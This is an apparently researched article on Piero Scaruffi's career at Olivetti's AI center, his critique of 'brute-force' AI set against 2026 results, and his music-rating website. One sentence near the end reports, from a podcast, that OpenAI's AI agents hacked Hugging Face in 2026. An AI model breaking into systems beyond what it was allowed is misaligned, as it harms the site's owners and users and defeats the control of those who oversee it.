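# Piero Scaruffi: from Olivetti's artificial intelligence center to the cultural history of Silicon Valley

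## Education in Turin and the Olivetti artificial intelligence center

Piero Scaruffi (born 1955) is an Italian-American writer, lecturer and software engineer who has written about thirty books on subjects from rock music to artificial intelligence. He comes from Trivero, a small town in Piedmont, and took a degree in mathematics at Turin in 1980. He then worked as a software consultant and, from 1982, for Olivetti, the Italian maker of typewriters and computers. In 1985 he founded an artificial intelligence center there, with offices in Italy and California. He launched the website scaruffi.com in the mid-1990s, spent 1995–96 at Stanford as a visiting scholar, and worked for the Silicon Valley company IntelliCorp from 1999 to 2003. In 2008 he started the LASER talks, a public series for artists and scientists, and in 2011 he published a history of Silicon Valley with Arun Rao. Leonardo/ISAST,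 the society that coordinates the talks, describes him in its profile *piero scaruffi* as a cultural historian and cognitive scientist.

Most of this record is Scaruffi's own account. The main documents are a résumé, a biography, a list of papers and a page of press clippings, all on his website. Most profiles elsewhere are not independent of his account. European Forum Alpbach's *Piero Scaruffi*, written for a conference in Austria, gives the same Olivetti dates in nearly the same words as his own *Piero Scaruffi's academic Biography*, so it does not independently confirm them. Job titles, staff numbers and claims to have been first come from him unless another source is cited beside them.

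### Mathematics, then software

Scaruffi's résumé begins with a computer science diploma from the Peano Institute in Turin in 1974, with a mark of 60 out of 60 on the scale Italian secondary schools then used. He earned his degree at the University of Turin in mathematics, with top marks and honors, though he specialized in a physics subject, general relativity, which is Einstein's theory of gravity. His thesis, also in physics, proposed a model of quark dynamics, the behavior of the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

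The date of his degree is less certain. The résumé gives 1980, while Thinkjar Collective's *Piero Scaruffi*, a contributor's profile that otherwise follows his own biography closely, gives 1982. The earlier date is more likely because it fits the start of his consulting work. Scaruffi's *Main technical papers presented at conferences and lectures* also lists two Turin theses that he helped supervise in 1982, which would be unusual for someone who had just graduated.

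From 1980 to 1982 he worked for SofTec, an Italian software firm, on projects in several European countries that ranged from databases to communications. The two theses of 1982 dealt with similar subjects, one with a file system for faster access to relational databases and the other with an editor for a data management system. Then he joined Olivetti. According to *Ing. C. Olivetti & C., S.p.A.*, a company history, Olivetti had long been a world leader in typewriters and moved heavily into information technology in the 1980s under its chairman, Carlo De Benedetti.

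Scaruffi's résumé and biography give different locations for his first work for Olivetti. The résumé places him in Italy from 1982 to 1984, as a senior software engineer working on user interfaces, operating systems and an e-mail system. In the biography, he moves to California in 1983 to join Olivetti's Advanced Technology Center in Cupertino, where he works on "Arpanet/Internet and object-oriented technologies" (the Arpanet was the American research network that grew into the Internet). Both pages mention the e-mail system, which the biography dates to 1983 and describes as made for a Unix-like operating system. He may have stayed on the Italian payroll while working in Cupertino, but neither page says so. In *My history before the Web*, Scaruffi dates his first reports from California for the Italian music magazine *Rockerilla* to 1983, which slightly supports the biography's date for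 the move.

According to his biography, Scaruffi worked in 1984 on the first version of Smalltalk for a personal computer. The claim that Olivetti's version was the first comes only from Scaruffi himself. Smalltalk is a programming language developed by researchers at Xerox in the 1970s. In most languages of the time, a program was a list of instructions that operated on separate data. In Smalltalk, everything is an "object", a bundle of data together with the procedures that may use it, and a program runs by passing messages between objects. To move a window on the screen, for example, a programmer sends the window object a message with the new position, and the object's own procedure redraws it. Programmers can later rewrite that procedure without changing the rest of the program. Smalltalk included windows, menus and editing tools and ran on costly research machines, so it was difficult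 to fit onto a personal computer, which had far less memory and speed.

### The artificial intelligence center

Scaruffi founded the center in 1985. According to his résumé, it was a single organization with operations in Italy and California, and he managed both, reporting to Olivetti's vice-president for research and development. Part of its purpose was to connect the company with research abroad, and he set up cooperative programs between Olivetti and universities in several countries. He lists its research areas as knowledge-based systems, neural networks and natural language processing.

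The Italian office was in Ivrea, Olivetti's home town near Turin. A photograph that Scaruffi dates to April 1987 shows him there with Grazia Butera, Marco Tilli, Marino Segnan, Carla Bonci, Cinzia Donalisio and two interns. Butera and Donalisio are also co-authors on his list of papers, which makes the Ivrea group the best documented part of the center. The California office was in Cupertino, and Scaruffi emphasizes it more in his later writing. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) calls the whole center "Silicon Valley-based".

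Scaruffi puts the staff at 62 engineers but doesn't give a year or say how many worked in each of the two countries. For comparison, Caravita's survey in *Selections From White Paper on Artificial Intelligence in Italy* (1988) used data from late 1986 and early 1987 and counted 135 Italian teams with 955 people, about seven per team. The 31 teams formed in 1985, the year of Olivetti's center, had 201 people. If all 62 of Scaruffi's engineers had been in Italy by then, they would have made up almost a third of that group. The survey's seven teams at data-processing multinationals had only 57 people in total. Caravita does not name Olivetti, so we can't tell which category its staff fell into, or whether the survey included them. Still, 62 makes more sense as a total for both countries, or as the figure for a later year when the staff was larger, than as the size of the Ivrea office in 1986.

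In his résumé, Scaruffi also claims joint projects with Yale, Caltech and Stanford, but he gives no subject, date or partner for any of them. The theses he lists from the Olivetti years were written at Turin and Pisa, and none of the paper titles suggests a link to an American university.

### How an expert system worked

Most of what the center published concerns expert systems, programs that give advice on a narrow subject by applying rules taken down from people who know it. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, a set of wall panels for an exhibition of 1985–86, puts the number of rules in such a program at hundreds or thousands, each with an IF part and a THEN part. Three invented rules for repairing an office computer are enough to show the method:

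1. IF the fan is turning, THEN the power supply works.
2. IF the power supply works, and the screen is dark, and a spare screen is dark too, THEN the video board is faulty.
3. IF the video board is faulty, and the machine is under guarantee, THEN send a free replacement board.

A technician enters three facts: the fan is turning, both screens are dark, and the guarantee is valid. The program looks for a rule whose conditions are all met. It finds rule 1, which adds "the power supply works" to its store of facts. That completes the conditions of rule 2, which adds "the video board is faulty". This triggers rule 3, which concludes that the board is free. The program combined the three rules itself, as nobody had written one that leads directly from a turning fan to a free board. It can print the steps if the technician asks how it reached its conclusion.

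This is forward chaining, from facts to conclusions. Backward chaining starts with a hypothesis and looks for facts that would prove it. To test whether the video board is faulty, for example, the program finds that rule 2 would prove it and tries to establish that rule's conditions. Rule 1 can establish the first, so the program prompts the technician for information about the fan, then about the two screens. It skips the guarantee, which has no bearing on the fault. The museum's panels describe a practical use of each method. Campbell Soup and Texas Instruments used backward chaining to trace faults in the cookers that sterilize canned food, and the oil-services company Schlumberger used forward chaining to interpret the tilt of rock layers around a borehole.

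Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reserve the term "knowledge-based" for systems that hold their knowledge in an explicit store and have some flexibility in using it. The example they give of an ordinary program is a payroll program, which contains expert knowledge in the form of tax rules. Its programmers have built in a single use for those rules, so somebody would have to recode it to get tax advice out of it. A store containing the repair rules above could be used both to diagnose a machine and to train a new technician, and both uses appear in the Olivetti papers.

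### What the center published

Scaruffi lists eleven technical papers from 1986 to 1991, nine of them with co-authors. The titles give a fair idea of the center's projects but don't show how well any of them worked.

Two papers are about configuration, the job of choosing the parts of a computer system so that they fit together. In Vienna in 1986, Butera and Scaruffi presented one on configuring software, and in 1991 a group of four presented another on configuring products. Configuration was a natural task for a computer maker. Xcon, a program that John McDermott built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, also did this job, and Scaruffi counts it among the early landmarks of the field.

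Two papers from 1988 deal with another theme, repair. One, given in Detroit, concerns finding faults in circuit boards. The other describes a system for diagnosing machines remotely with a "dual-blackboard architecture", meaning that it had two shared stores where separate parts of the program posted partial results for the others to use. Other papers deal with advice for managers and with tutoring programs. Most of the papers on the list concern expert systems. This was typical of Italy, where 126 of the 135 teams in Caravita's survey had projects in that area.

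Some of this work seems to have started with students. Scaruffi says he supervised about twenty graduate theses together with Italian professors, and several Pisa thesis titles reappear as conference papers within about a year. A 1985 thesis on dividing a knowledge base into "knowledge modules" preceded a paper on knowledge modules in Montreal in 1986, and a 1987 thesis on an expert system for board troubleshooting preceded the Detroit paper. This is decent evidence that the center's link with Pisa produced results, and there is less evidence for its links with the three American universities.

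The other two research areas are much less well documented. Natural language appears in two Pisa theses on text understanding, from 1986 and 1987, but in none of the conference titles. Neural networks appear once, in a 1991 paper by Qian, Russi and Scaruffi on generating production rules (IF-THEN rules) from neural networks. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units, so nobody has to interview an expert, but people cannot read the resulting numbers. Turning those numbers into rules would give a readable expert system without the interviews. The title does not show whether Qian, Russi and Scaruffi achieved this or what kind of problem they worked on.

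### Reception in Italy

The clippings on Scaruffi's page show that the press covered him and the center in 1986 and 1987. The business weekly *Mondo Economico* interviewed him in October 1986 and again in April 1987. The computing magazine *Informatica Oggi* also ran an article summarizing the center's work that April. In August 1987 six national newspapers, including *Corriere della Sera*, *La Stampa* and *Il Sole 24 Ore*, quoted him in seven articles. An American newsletter, *Applied Artificial Intelligence Reporter*, mentioned the California office the same month.

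The articles appeared in August because the tenth world conference on artificial intelligence was meeting in Milan, where l'Unità (1987) counted 2,300 participants from 32 countries. Newspapers needed an Italian who could explain the subject, and the head of Olivetti's center was an obvious person to call. The many quotations are therefore good evidence of his standing as a spokesman, but weak evidence of what anyone thought of the center's research.

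*L'Unità* interviewed Luigi Stringa, who directed a research institute in Trento. Stringa said that programs could already reproduce the skills of a Nobel laureate but not the common sense of a three-year-old. He saw poor reasoning as one large problem with expert systems, and the high cost of transferring an expert's knowledge into a program as another. He thought he could sell 5,000 custom-made systems within hours if he had them, but he warned that the field's popularity was raising expectations it would not meet.

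According to Caravita, Italian teams had completed 230 projects, but 56 percent of these were feasibility studies or demonstration prototypes, and no more than two or three systems were in everyday use in Italian companies. It is unclear from Scaruffi's papers and clippings whether any of the Olivetti center's systems reached everyday use. He lists marketing material from 1989 and an advertisement in the American magazine *Byte*, so the company was at least trying to attract customers.

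No account of the center by a former colleague, a partner university or a historian of Olivetti has been found. The *Informatica Oggi* article comes closest, and the company's shareholder letters from those years may be worth checking for another.

### Leaving Olivetti, and IntelliCorp

Scaruffi gives two dates for the end of his time at the center. His page of clippings lists him as its founding director from 1985 to 1991. His résumé lists him as its manager from 1985 to 1995, which leaves no gap before his visit to Stanford. Both could be true if he gave up the directorship in 1991 and stayed on in a lesser post, but according to the résumé he ran both sites for the whole decade. The dated material fits 1991 better. His last papers on expert systems and neural networks are from that year, when he also began writing for the computer magazine *ZeroUno*, where his column soon became "Qui Silicon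 Valley" ("Silicon Valley here"). A manager can stop publishing without leaving his job, so 1995 remains possible, but only the résumé supports it.

The Leonardo/ISAST profile credits Scaruffi with pioneering artificial intelligence in the early 1980s. In his own book, Scaruffi dates his entry into the field to 1985, although a 1984 thesis on his list, about retrieving documents with a semantic network (a map of concepts and the links between them), suggests that he was interested a little earlier. By 1985 Mycin, the Stanford program for medical diagnosis that he treats as one of the first expert systems, was thirteen years old. "Pioneer" is therefore too strong for the field as a whole, though it may be fair for Italian industry, where most teams were as new as his.

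Scaruffi's next listed job in the software industry after the Stanford visit was as a senior architect at IntelliCorp, from 1999 to 2003. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford co-founded the company in 1980, and Scaruffi names it in his book, with Teknowledge, as one of the first major start-ups for expert systems. IntelliCorp made KEE, a kit for building such programs, which Caravita lists among the expensive tools that the laboratories of big Italian companies were buying in 1986. Scaruffi arrived long after the expert systems boom had ended, and his résumé does not describe what he built there. He has worked as a software consultant since 2003, and since 2007 he has also listed himself as founder and president of a Silicon Valley Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

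## University posts, books on the mind and his view of artificial intelligence

Scaruffi has also held three university posts, none of them on a permanent faculty. He was a visiting scholar at Harvard in 1984 and at Stanford in 1995–96, and he lectured for UC Berkeley Extension, which runs courses for the general public.

Scaruffi's résumé mentions Harvard in a single line, which lists artificial intelligence as the subject but gives no host, project or length of stay. He was already working for Olivetti that year, so the visit was probably short. The visit and the 1984 thesis on his list of papers suggest that he was interested in the field before he founded the center.

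He writes more about Stanford. He studied theories of consciousness and adaptive, self-organizing systems, in which order arises from many parts interacting without a central plan, as in an ant colony. He also compiled an online bibliography of books on mind, life and consciousness.

At Berkeley, Scaruffi taught "The Nature of Mind" and "A History of Knowledge". His résumé dates this teaching to 1999–2014, while his page of old clippings dates it to 1988–2003 and reproduces a course catalog that he labels 1988. Both include the years 1999 to 2003. If 1988 is a mistake for 1998, the starting dates are only a year apart, but he would have had to make the mistake twice. The clippings page may give 2003 as the end date only because its last class is from that year.

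### Books on the mind

Scaruffi published a book on artificial intelligence in Italian in 1987 and another, *La Mente Artificiale* ("The Artificial Mind"), in 1991. A philosopher reviewed the second book harshly, and Scaruffi reproduces the review among his clippings and calls it "scathing".

His later books on the mind are in English. *Thinking about Thought* (2003) surveys the philosophical arguments for and against machine intelligence. Scaruffi refers readers to it for debates that he thinks younger people have missed, such as the one over the "Chinese room", a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the symbols. He concluded that a computer understands nothing, because it too only follows such rules. Scaruffi returned to the argument in his lecture slides about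 ChatGPT, *Generative A.I. in Context* (2023). Next to a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, he notes that the fake Chinese speaker would also need knowledge about everything, and that a chatbot stores knowledge as well as speaking.

*The Nature of Consciousness* (2006) covers the subject of his year at Stanford and has nearly the same title as his Berkeley course. Scaruffi still considers consciousness essential to any comparison of minds and machines. He writes that leaving it off a list of cognitive tasks is like leaving Beethoven off a list of musicians because nobody can explain his talent.

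Franco Angeli, an established Milan publisher, issued *La Mente Artificiale*. Scaruffi published *Intelligence is not Artificial* himself. The opening pages of the 2016 edition name no publisher, and Scaruffi holds the copyright and directs permission requests to his website.

### *Intelligence is not Artificial*

He sets out his view of artificial intelligence at length in this book, which grew out of *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon* (Scaruffi, 2013), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than humans improve themselves and humans can no longer predict progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea.

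The first edition appeared in 2013 as *Demystifying Machine Intelligence*. (Scaruffi's résumé dates the book to 2012, but he writes in its preface that he began it in September 2013.) He revised it under the present title in 2016 and expanded it to about 500 pages in April 2018. More than ninety of the 201 entries in its table of contents were added in 2018, most of them on the history of the field. Scaruffi kept the same thesis but changed his examples. *Demystifying Machine Intelligence* opened with a machine that had beaten the world chess champion, and by 2016 he had replaced chess with go, a harder game for computers.

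In the preface he gives five reasons for not being afraid of artificial intelligence:

1. A look at the facts makes most of its achievements less impressive.
2. Machines seem intelligent mainly because people build structured environments for them.
3. Other periods of history also had accelerating progress.
4. Superhuman, or at least non-human, intelligence has always existed.
5. What happens to human intelligence worries him more than what happens to machine intelligence.

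He adds that he is afraid intelligent machines "will not come soon enough". People still die of disease and in dangerous jobs, and aging societies will need more help.

### Brute force and common sense

Scaruffi criticizes AI's achievements as the product of what he calls brute-force AI, which succeeds through large amounts of data and computing power rather than new ideas about intelligence. His main example is Google Brain, a research project at Google. In June 2012 its researchers used 16,000 processors to run a neural network with more than a billion connections on millions of still frames from videos. The network identified the shape of a cat as a feature shared by many frames. Scaruffi objects that a kitten can do this in a split second, and that the only reason nobody tried it thirty years earlier was that computers were too slow and expensive.

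He also estimates that AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat go masters, drew about 440,000 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concludes that matching everything else a go player can do might take more than the 15 terawatts that all nations consume. At AlphaGo's rate, 15 terawatts would run about 34 million machines. His argument therefore assumes that a person has tens of millions of separate skills, each requiring its own machine. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, have undercut that assumption. In his 2023 slides, Scaruffi describes one of them, GPT-3, as a single model for answering questions, summarizing and translating.

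His point about learning is better. He cites a 2017 study by Pedro Tsividis of MIT in which people took minutes to reach a level at Atari video games that DeepMind's program needed hundreds of hours to reach. He also says that a child recognizes cakes after seeing and tasting a few, while a network needs thousands of pictures. This shows that networks learn less efficiently than people, but not that there is a limit to what they can learn with plenty of data and computing power.

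Scaruffi also finds that artificial intelligence lacks common sense, the almost endless knowledge of ordinary things. He writes that it is easier to describe mathematically how a master plays chess than how a waiter cleans a table. He also mentions Google's photo software, which labeled a Black couple as gorillas in 2015. According to Scaruffi, the engineers changed the code so that by 2017 the program almost never used the label, even for obvious pictures of gorillas.

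Later tests gave him some support. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 finding by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis does not affect the total of 190, yet every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations. Those models are older than the ones that produced the 2026 results, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems.

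### The results of 2026

In the book's recap, Scaruffi judges brute-force AI "unlikely to succeed outside problems of pattern recognition". Mathematics is a fair test of this claim because he raises the subject himself. In a chapter on scientific discovery, he quotes Alan Turing's view that mathematical reasoning combines intuition with ingenuity, asks how a program could simulate them, and calls a 1976 attempt at Stanford half-baked.

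In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Tao meant a blind search through candidates, which is narrower than Scaruffi's sense of the term, but neither result resembles recognizing cats.

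Scaruffi could reply that these models are no longer brute-force AI. He never claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level ability across the board) was impossible, and in a postscript he insists he said only that it would take a major revolution in the field. The transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that language models are built on, might be that revolution. In the 2023 slides he compares it to John von Neumann's 1945 design for the general-purpose computer. But on another slide he attributes the success of chatbots to bigger data and computational speed, which is what he means by brute force. He was too pessimistic in either case, because brute force has gone well beyond pattern recognition if he is right about chatbots, and the revolution had already begun when he published the 2018 edition if the transformer was that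 revolution.

Another of his defenses is harder to test. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained that people stop calling something artificial intelligence once a machine can do it. Scaruffi thinks they are right to stop, because each solution so far has turned out to be demanding mathematics on fast computers. One could dismiss the new proofs in the same way, but then no achievement by a computer could ever count as evidence against his view.

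He was also wrong about machines that help to build better machines. In the 2013 essay he described this as a premise of the Singularity and objected that "we don't even have software that can write other software". By 2018 Scaruffi was more careful, writing that machines were becoming learning agents but could not yet design them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has since studied research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. This falls short of a Singularity, but it is an early form of the process Scaruffi considered remote.

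His long-range forecast is harder to judge. He estimates that it will take roughly 200,000 years to get a machine that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need common sense and social skills. That is the time he thinks evolution would need to produce a new species at least as intelligent as ours. He also asks when a machine built by incremental steps from existing ones could hold a conversation like the one in his book, and answers "Never". He reached both answers by projecting the slow progress he had seen. The proofs make that projection unreliable, though they do not show that a machine can do every kind of mental work.

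### Structured environments

In his most original argument, Scaruffi attributes a machine's success to the environment in which it works, much as one might credit the rails when a train goes the right way. In some poor countries, he writes, a bus may be an unmarked truck with no fixed stop, timetable or fare, and the passenger has to ask, bargain and hope that the driver remembers where to stop. A robot could far more easily ride a bus in a rich country, where the stop is marked, the fare is fixed and a screen shows the next station.

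Scaruffi says the same thing happens to jobs. Employers first reduce a job to a sequence of steps, usually to save money, and then hand the remaining steps to a machine. A sandwich chain has already scripted its questions and recipes, so a robot could take over as soon as it costs less than a teenage worker. His friend Steve Kaufman, a pediatrician, found that his work increasingly consisted of filling in forms and clicking buttons, which a nurse practitioner could do. But Kaufman pointed out that a doctor who never bonds with an asthmatic patient may cure the asthma without noticing that the patient is suicidal.

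One prediction he drew from this, that self-driving cars would need roads fitted with devices to direct them at every moment, has failed. Waymo's driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in San Francisco since 2023 on streets without such devices. However, the taxis use detailed maps, which Scaruffi counts as part of the structure, and San Francisco's traffic is much easier to drive in than that of Lagos or Tehran, his examples of hard places to drive.

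The results of 2026 hardly affect the broader argument. Mathematics is about as structured as an environment can be, since every term has an exact definition and others can check a proof line by line. METR's estimate, too, is for well-specified tasks. A podcast episode of July 2026, *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026* (2026), lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It cites attempts to measure that gap, including a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Scaruffi was asking much the same question years earlier, and that part of his book has aged best.

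### Earlier progress and superhuman clocks

Scaruffi disputes the idea that progress is accelerating as never before. He points to the years around 1900, when the telephone, the radio, the car, the airplane, quantum mechanics and relativity arrived in quick succession, and he thinks innovation has since declined. He cites the economist Robert Gordon, who found that innovation had slowed since 1970, and a 2016 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity was falling sharply.

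This is a good reply to people who think their own age is unique, but a weaker one to the Singularity. The inventors of 1900 did not build machines that could help with the next invention, so we can learn little from their example about what happens when machines can. METR's finding doesn't refute his history, since it covers one company's models and not technology as a whole.

Scaruffi's claim that superhuman intelligence is already here depends on a wide definition. A clock measures time better than any person, and many animals do things that people cannot. These examples are a useful reminder that intelligence is not one scale with humans at the top. But people who worry about superintelligence mean a machine that can plan and improve itself, and a clock can't do either.

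He also compares belief in the Singularity to religion. In his view, people once explained the world by a God whom humans could not understand, and now some expect to build a machine that humans will not understand, sometimes with the promise of immortality. The comparison may help to explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't help to settle whether such machines are possible.

### The dangers he does see

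Scaruffi fears stupid machines with authority over people. At a Bay Area university where he held evening events, the computers kept the air conditioning running on cold summer nights, and people came to class in winter coats. Even after months of asking, nobody could find out who could reset the thermostat. He sees the same problem in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed more than 300 people. The pilots could not counter a flight-control system that kept pushing the nose down.

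Scaruffi thinks the larger danger is what such systems do to people. Rules and automated procedures remove the need to think, and people lose skills such as arithmetic and finding their way. He writes that structuring an environment also means removing the unpredictable behavior of the humans in it. He calls the result "vast algorithmic bureaucracies" and says they can grow with or without machines. He jokes that if people get dumb enough, machines will overtake them without improving much, and that the proper word for this will be "subhuman" intelligence.

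These examples support more worry about capable machines than he allows. His thermostat is dangerous because people cannot overrule it, and its stupidity only makes the mistake easy to see. A more capable system that people could not overrule would be at least as hard to live with. He does not discuss this possibility in the chapter.

He also thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts people from climate change, pollution and the exhaustion of cheap resources, which might end civilization first. Part of that argument is out of date, because winning board games is no longer the main achievement of artificial intelligence, as it was when he contrasted the field's record with that of climate science.

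### After ChatGPT

By April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scaruffi had changed his mind on some important points. In the slides, he says that the new method works, unlike the AI of his own generation, which "remains an unrealized utopia". A simple procedure for predicting the next word had produced writing that he thought could match or surpass human writing, and he asked whether this was a Copernican revolution, showing the mind to be less special than people had assumed. Ten years earlier, he had guessed that in 50 or 100 years machines might be able to read a novel. He now listed computers that read, write and even program among the turning points of information technology.

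He still had doubts about brute force. He asked whether language models were better than the alternatives or only better funded, and why anyone would use billions of parameters for a sum that a pocket calculator can do. His counterexample was NooK, a program that beat eight world champions at bridge in 2022 using a 1990 method based on logic and probability. He also dismissed most claims about AI-written code as hype.

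He mostly kept to the view, which he had argued in the preface, that new machines always create more and better-paid work. In the slides he supported this with American figures. Agriculture employed 41 percent of workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, while average pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $9,000 to $35,000. But he now conceded that illustrators, designers and artists would lose work to image generators.

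He thought machines still lacked a body. "We cloned the human mind, but not the human body," he wrote. In the 2013 essay he had already proposed replacing Turing's test with a "Scaruffi Test", in which a robot and a human each get a soccer ball and the better dribbler wins. The mathematical results of 2026 don't bear on that test, but they contradict another statement in the slides, that the new AIs are at best equal to us, since the OpenAI model settled a question that had been open for eighty years.

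No later statement by Scaruffi on the subject has come to light, so his view of the newer systems is unclear. In 2023 he offered the reassurance that ChatGPT only talks, and that people are more dangerous because they can follow words with actions. That would need revising, since OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in 2026, according to the July podcast episode.

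## The website scaruffi.com and the histories of music

Scaruffi is better known online for his opinions on rock music than for his work on artificial intelligence. His website, scaruffi.com, covers music, film, literature, history, politics, science and travel, and also hosts excerpts from his AI books and a history of Silicon Valley. He explains in *The rabid reviewer* (Marchini, 2020), a magazine profile, that he has a bad memory and started the site to record what he had read, watched and heard. He says that even when he moved to California for Olivetti, he was "much more interested in the music, honestly".

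### From magazines to the web

Scaruffi wrote for music magazines for more than a decade before he had a website. Reporting for *Rockerilla* let him meet some of the rock musicians he admired. In 1986 another Italian magazine, *Rockstar*, ran his articles on new-age music and on the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles, and around 1989 he reviewed albums for *Option*. In 1992 he interviewed two American experimental composers, Terry Riley and Pauline Oliveros, for *Giornale della Musica*.

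Scaruffi gives several dates for the start of his online writing. His biography dates his first e-zine, a magazine sent by e-mail, to 1985, but *piero scaruffi's music review*, the front page of his music section, dates it to 1983. The only e-mailed magazine among his clippings is *Nuova Musica*, which he started in 1992 for readers in Italy, so both earlier dates depend on his word. From 1986 to 1990 he also kept a database of his notes that people could download by file transfer, a way of copying files from a distant computer that predates the web. Few people outside universities and research laboratories had Internet access in those years, so he can't have had many readers.

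The database became a website in 1995, hosted by Stanford during his visit there. His résumé gives 1997 instead, and the front page of the music section gives 1998 as the birth of www.scaruffi.com. The 1995 and 1998 dates are compatible if he moved the site from Stanford to its own address in 1998. An archived Stanford page under his name, dated February 1997, fits this sequence but doesn't explain the résumé's date.

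By 2024 Scaruffi counted more than 6,000 articles on music, 2,000 on history and politics, and 1,000 each on cinema and on science and technology. The music figure is probably too low, since he had already claimed 6,000 biographies of musicians in 2010 and claims 8,600 elsewhere on the site.

### The books on music

Scaruffi says he wrote his first history of rock, which was not published, in 1974, when he was about nineteen. Between 1989 and 1997 the Italian publisher Arcana released nine of his music books. Six make up a history of rock from 1954 to the 1990s, and the others include a guide to avant-garde and new-age music and an encyclopedia of new-age music.

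His English books on music came later, starting with *A History of Rock Music* in 2003. Histories of jazz and of popular music before rock followed in 2007, and the two-volume *A History of Rock and Dance Music* in 2009. As with his AI books, he ended up publishing these largely on his own. The first came from iUniverse, a company that authors pay to publish their books, and the rest carry the imprint Omniware, which also appears on his books about consciousness and Silicon Valley.

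### How the music section works

Each musician or band has a page with a list of albums, a score out of ten for most of them, and a short critical biography. Other pages rank the best albums by year, by decade and of all time, and a continuous history of rock connects the artists. Scaruffi writes everything himself and codes the pages by hand in basic HTML. The design has hardly changed since 1995. He does get help with translation. In *When I Worked for the Greatest Website in the World*, Troy Sherman (2017) recalls that he became an intern for the site while still in high school and translated pages from Italian without knowing the language. He ran them through Google Translate, edited the result heavily and sometimes asked an Italian friend. Readers of the English pages can't always be sure that the wording is Scaruffi's own.

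The front page of the music section has a key to the scores. The examples below come from his page on the Beatles and from *The Best Rock Albums of 1966* (Scaruffi, 1998).

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best ever | No rock album |
| 9 | A masterpiece | Bob Dylan, *Blonde on Blonde* |
| 8 | Buy it now | Frank Zappa, *Freak Out* |
| 7 | Buy it eventually | Beach Boys, *Pet Sounds* |
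| 6 | Buy it if you are a fan | Beatles, *Magical Mystery Tour* |

Scaruffi doesn't define ratings below 6, so a 5 presumably means that even fans can do without the album. Sherman counted only three rock albums rated 9.5. One is *Rock Bottom* by the English musician Robert Wyatt, which leads *The Best Rock Albums of 1974* (Scaruffi, 1998). Another is *Trout Mask Replica* (1969) by Captain Beefheart, a harsh mixture of blues, free jazz and spoken poetry.

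Those two also top *Best Rock Albums of all Time* (Scaruffi, 1995), followed by the German group Faust, the Velvet Underground and the Doors. Scaruffi advises newcomers to rock to skip the first three and start with the fourth. All the albums from number 25 onward are tied, and he says his lists for each decade are much more accurate.

### The Beyoncé page

*Destiny's Child and Beyonce* (Scaruffi, 1999), which he has since extended to 2023, shows the scale in use. It lists seven solo albums by Beyoncé at the top with their ratings: 3 for *Dangerously in Love* (2003) and *I Am Sasha Fierce* (2008), 4 for *B'day* (2006) and *4* (2011), and 5 for *Beyoncé* (2013), *Lemonade* (2016) and *Renaissance* (2022). He then traces her career from Houston in 1990, when she was nine and her group Destiny's Child formed.

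Much of his commentary is about who made the songs. He thinks "Irreplaceable" is the only song that matters on *B'day*, and he credits it to Ne-Yo. He names three other songwriters for "Single Ladies". On *Renaissance* he identifies the older dance records behind the tracks, such as Chic's "Good Times" behind "Cuff It" and Donna Summer's "I Feel Love" behind "Summer Renaissance".

In his paragraph on *Lemonade*, Scaruffi calls Beyoncé "an industry artifact with no personality", a mediocre singer and an awful songwriter. He gives her credit for her films, though, and considers the one that accompanies *Lemonade* far more relevant than the music. He says she is perhaps unique among pop stars in her passion for the visual side of her work.

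Scaruffi's scores don't closely follow his written reviews. He writes that *Beyoncé* had no song worth mentioning, yet he scores it higher than *B'day*, in which he found one. He finds *Lemonade* less musical than *Beyoncé* but gives both a 5. In a 2016 interview with Sputnikmusic, a music review site, he said he often changes scores slightly to balance one band's ratings with everyone else's. His scores are best read as rough rankings among the thousands of albums he has heard.

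### What he listens for

Scaruffi begins an essay for readers who kept asking about his criteria by saying that he has no idea how he judges music and that he is a historian, not a critic. He wants to know who had an idea first and how it spread. He thinks most stars are famous because of marketing, so one can learn little about their music from their sales. The Velvet Underground interest him more because they had almost no help from the industry and, he says, still became the most influential band of all time.

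He also applies a test of consistency that he credits to his training in mathematics. If the Beatles are great because they were the first to use a sitar in a pop song, he argues, then the Tokens should be great for being the first to use an electronic instrument in one. The test is fair, and it applies to fans, who often praise a star for something that many forgotten musicians also did. But it only shows that being first is a poor argument for greatness, not that the Beatles' songs are bad.

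Novelty alone doesn't satisfy Scaruffi, since anyone can make a new noise by banging a kitchen utensil. Following the philosopher Theodor Adorno's view of Beethoven, he thinks the most powerful works use a familiar musical language to express something new.

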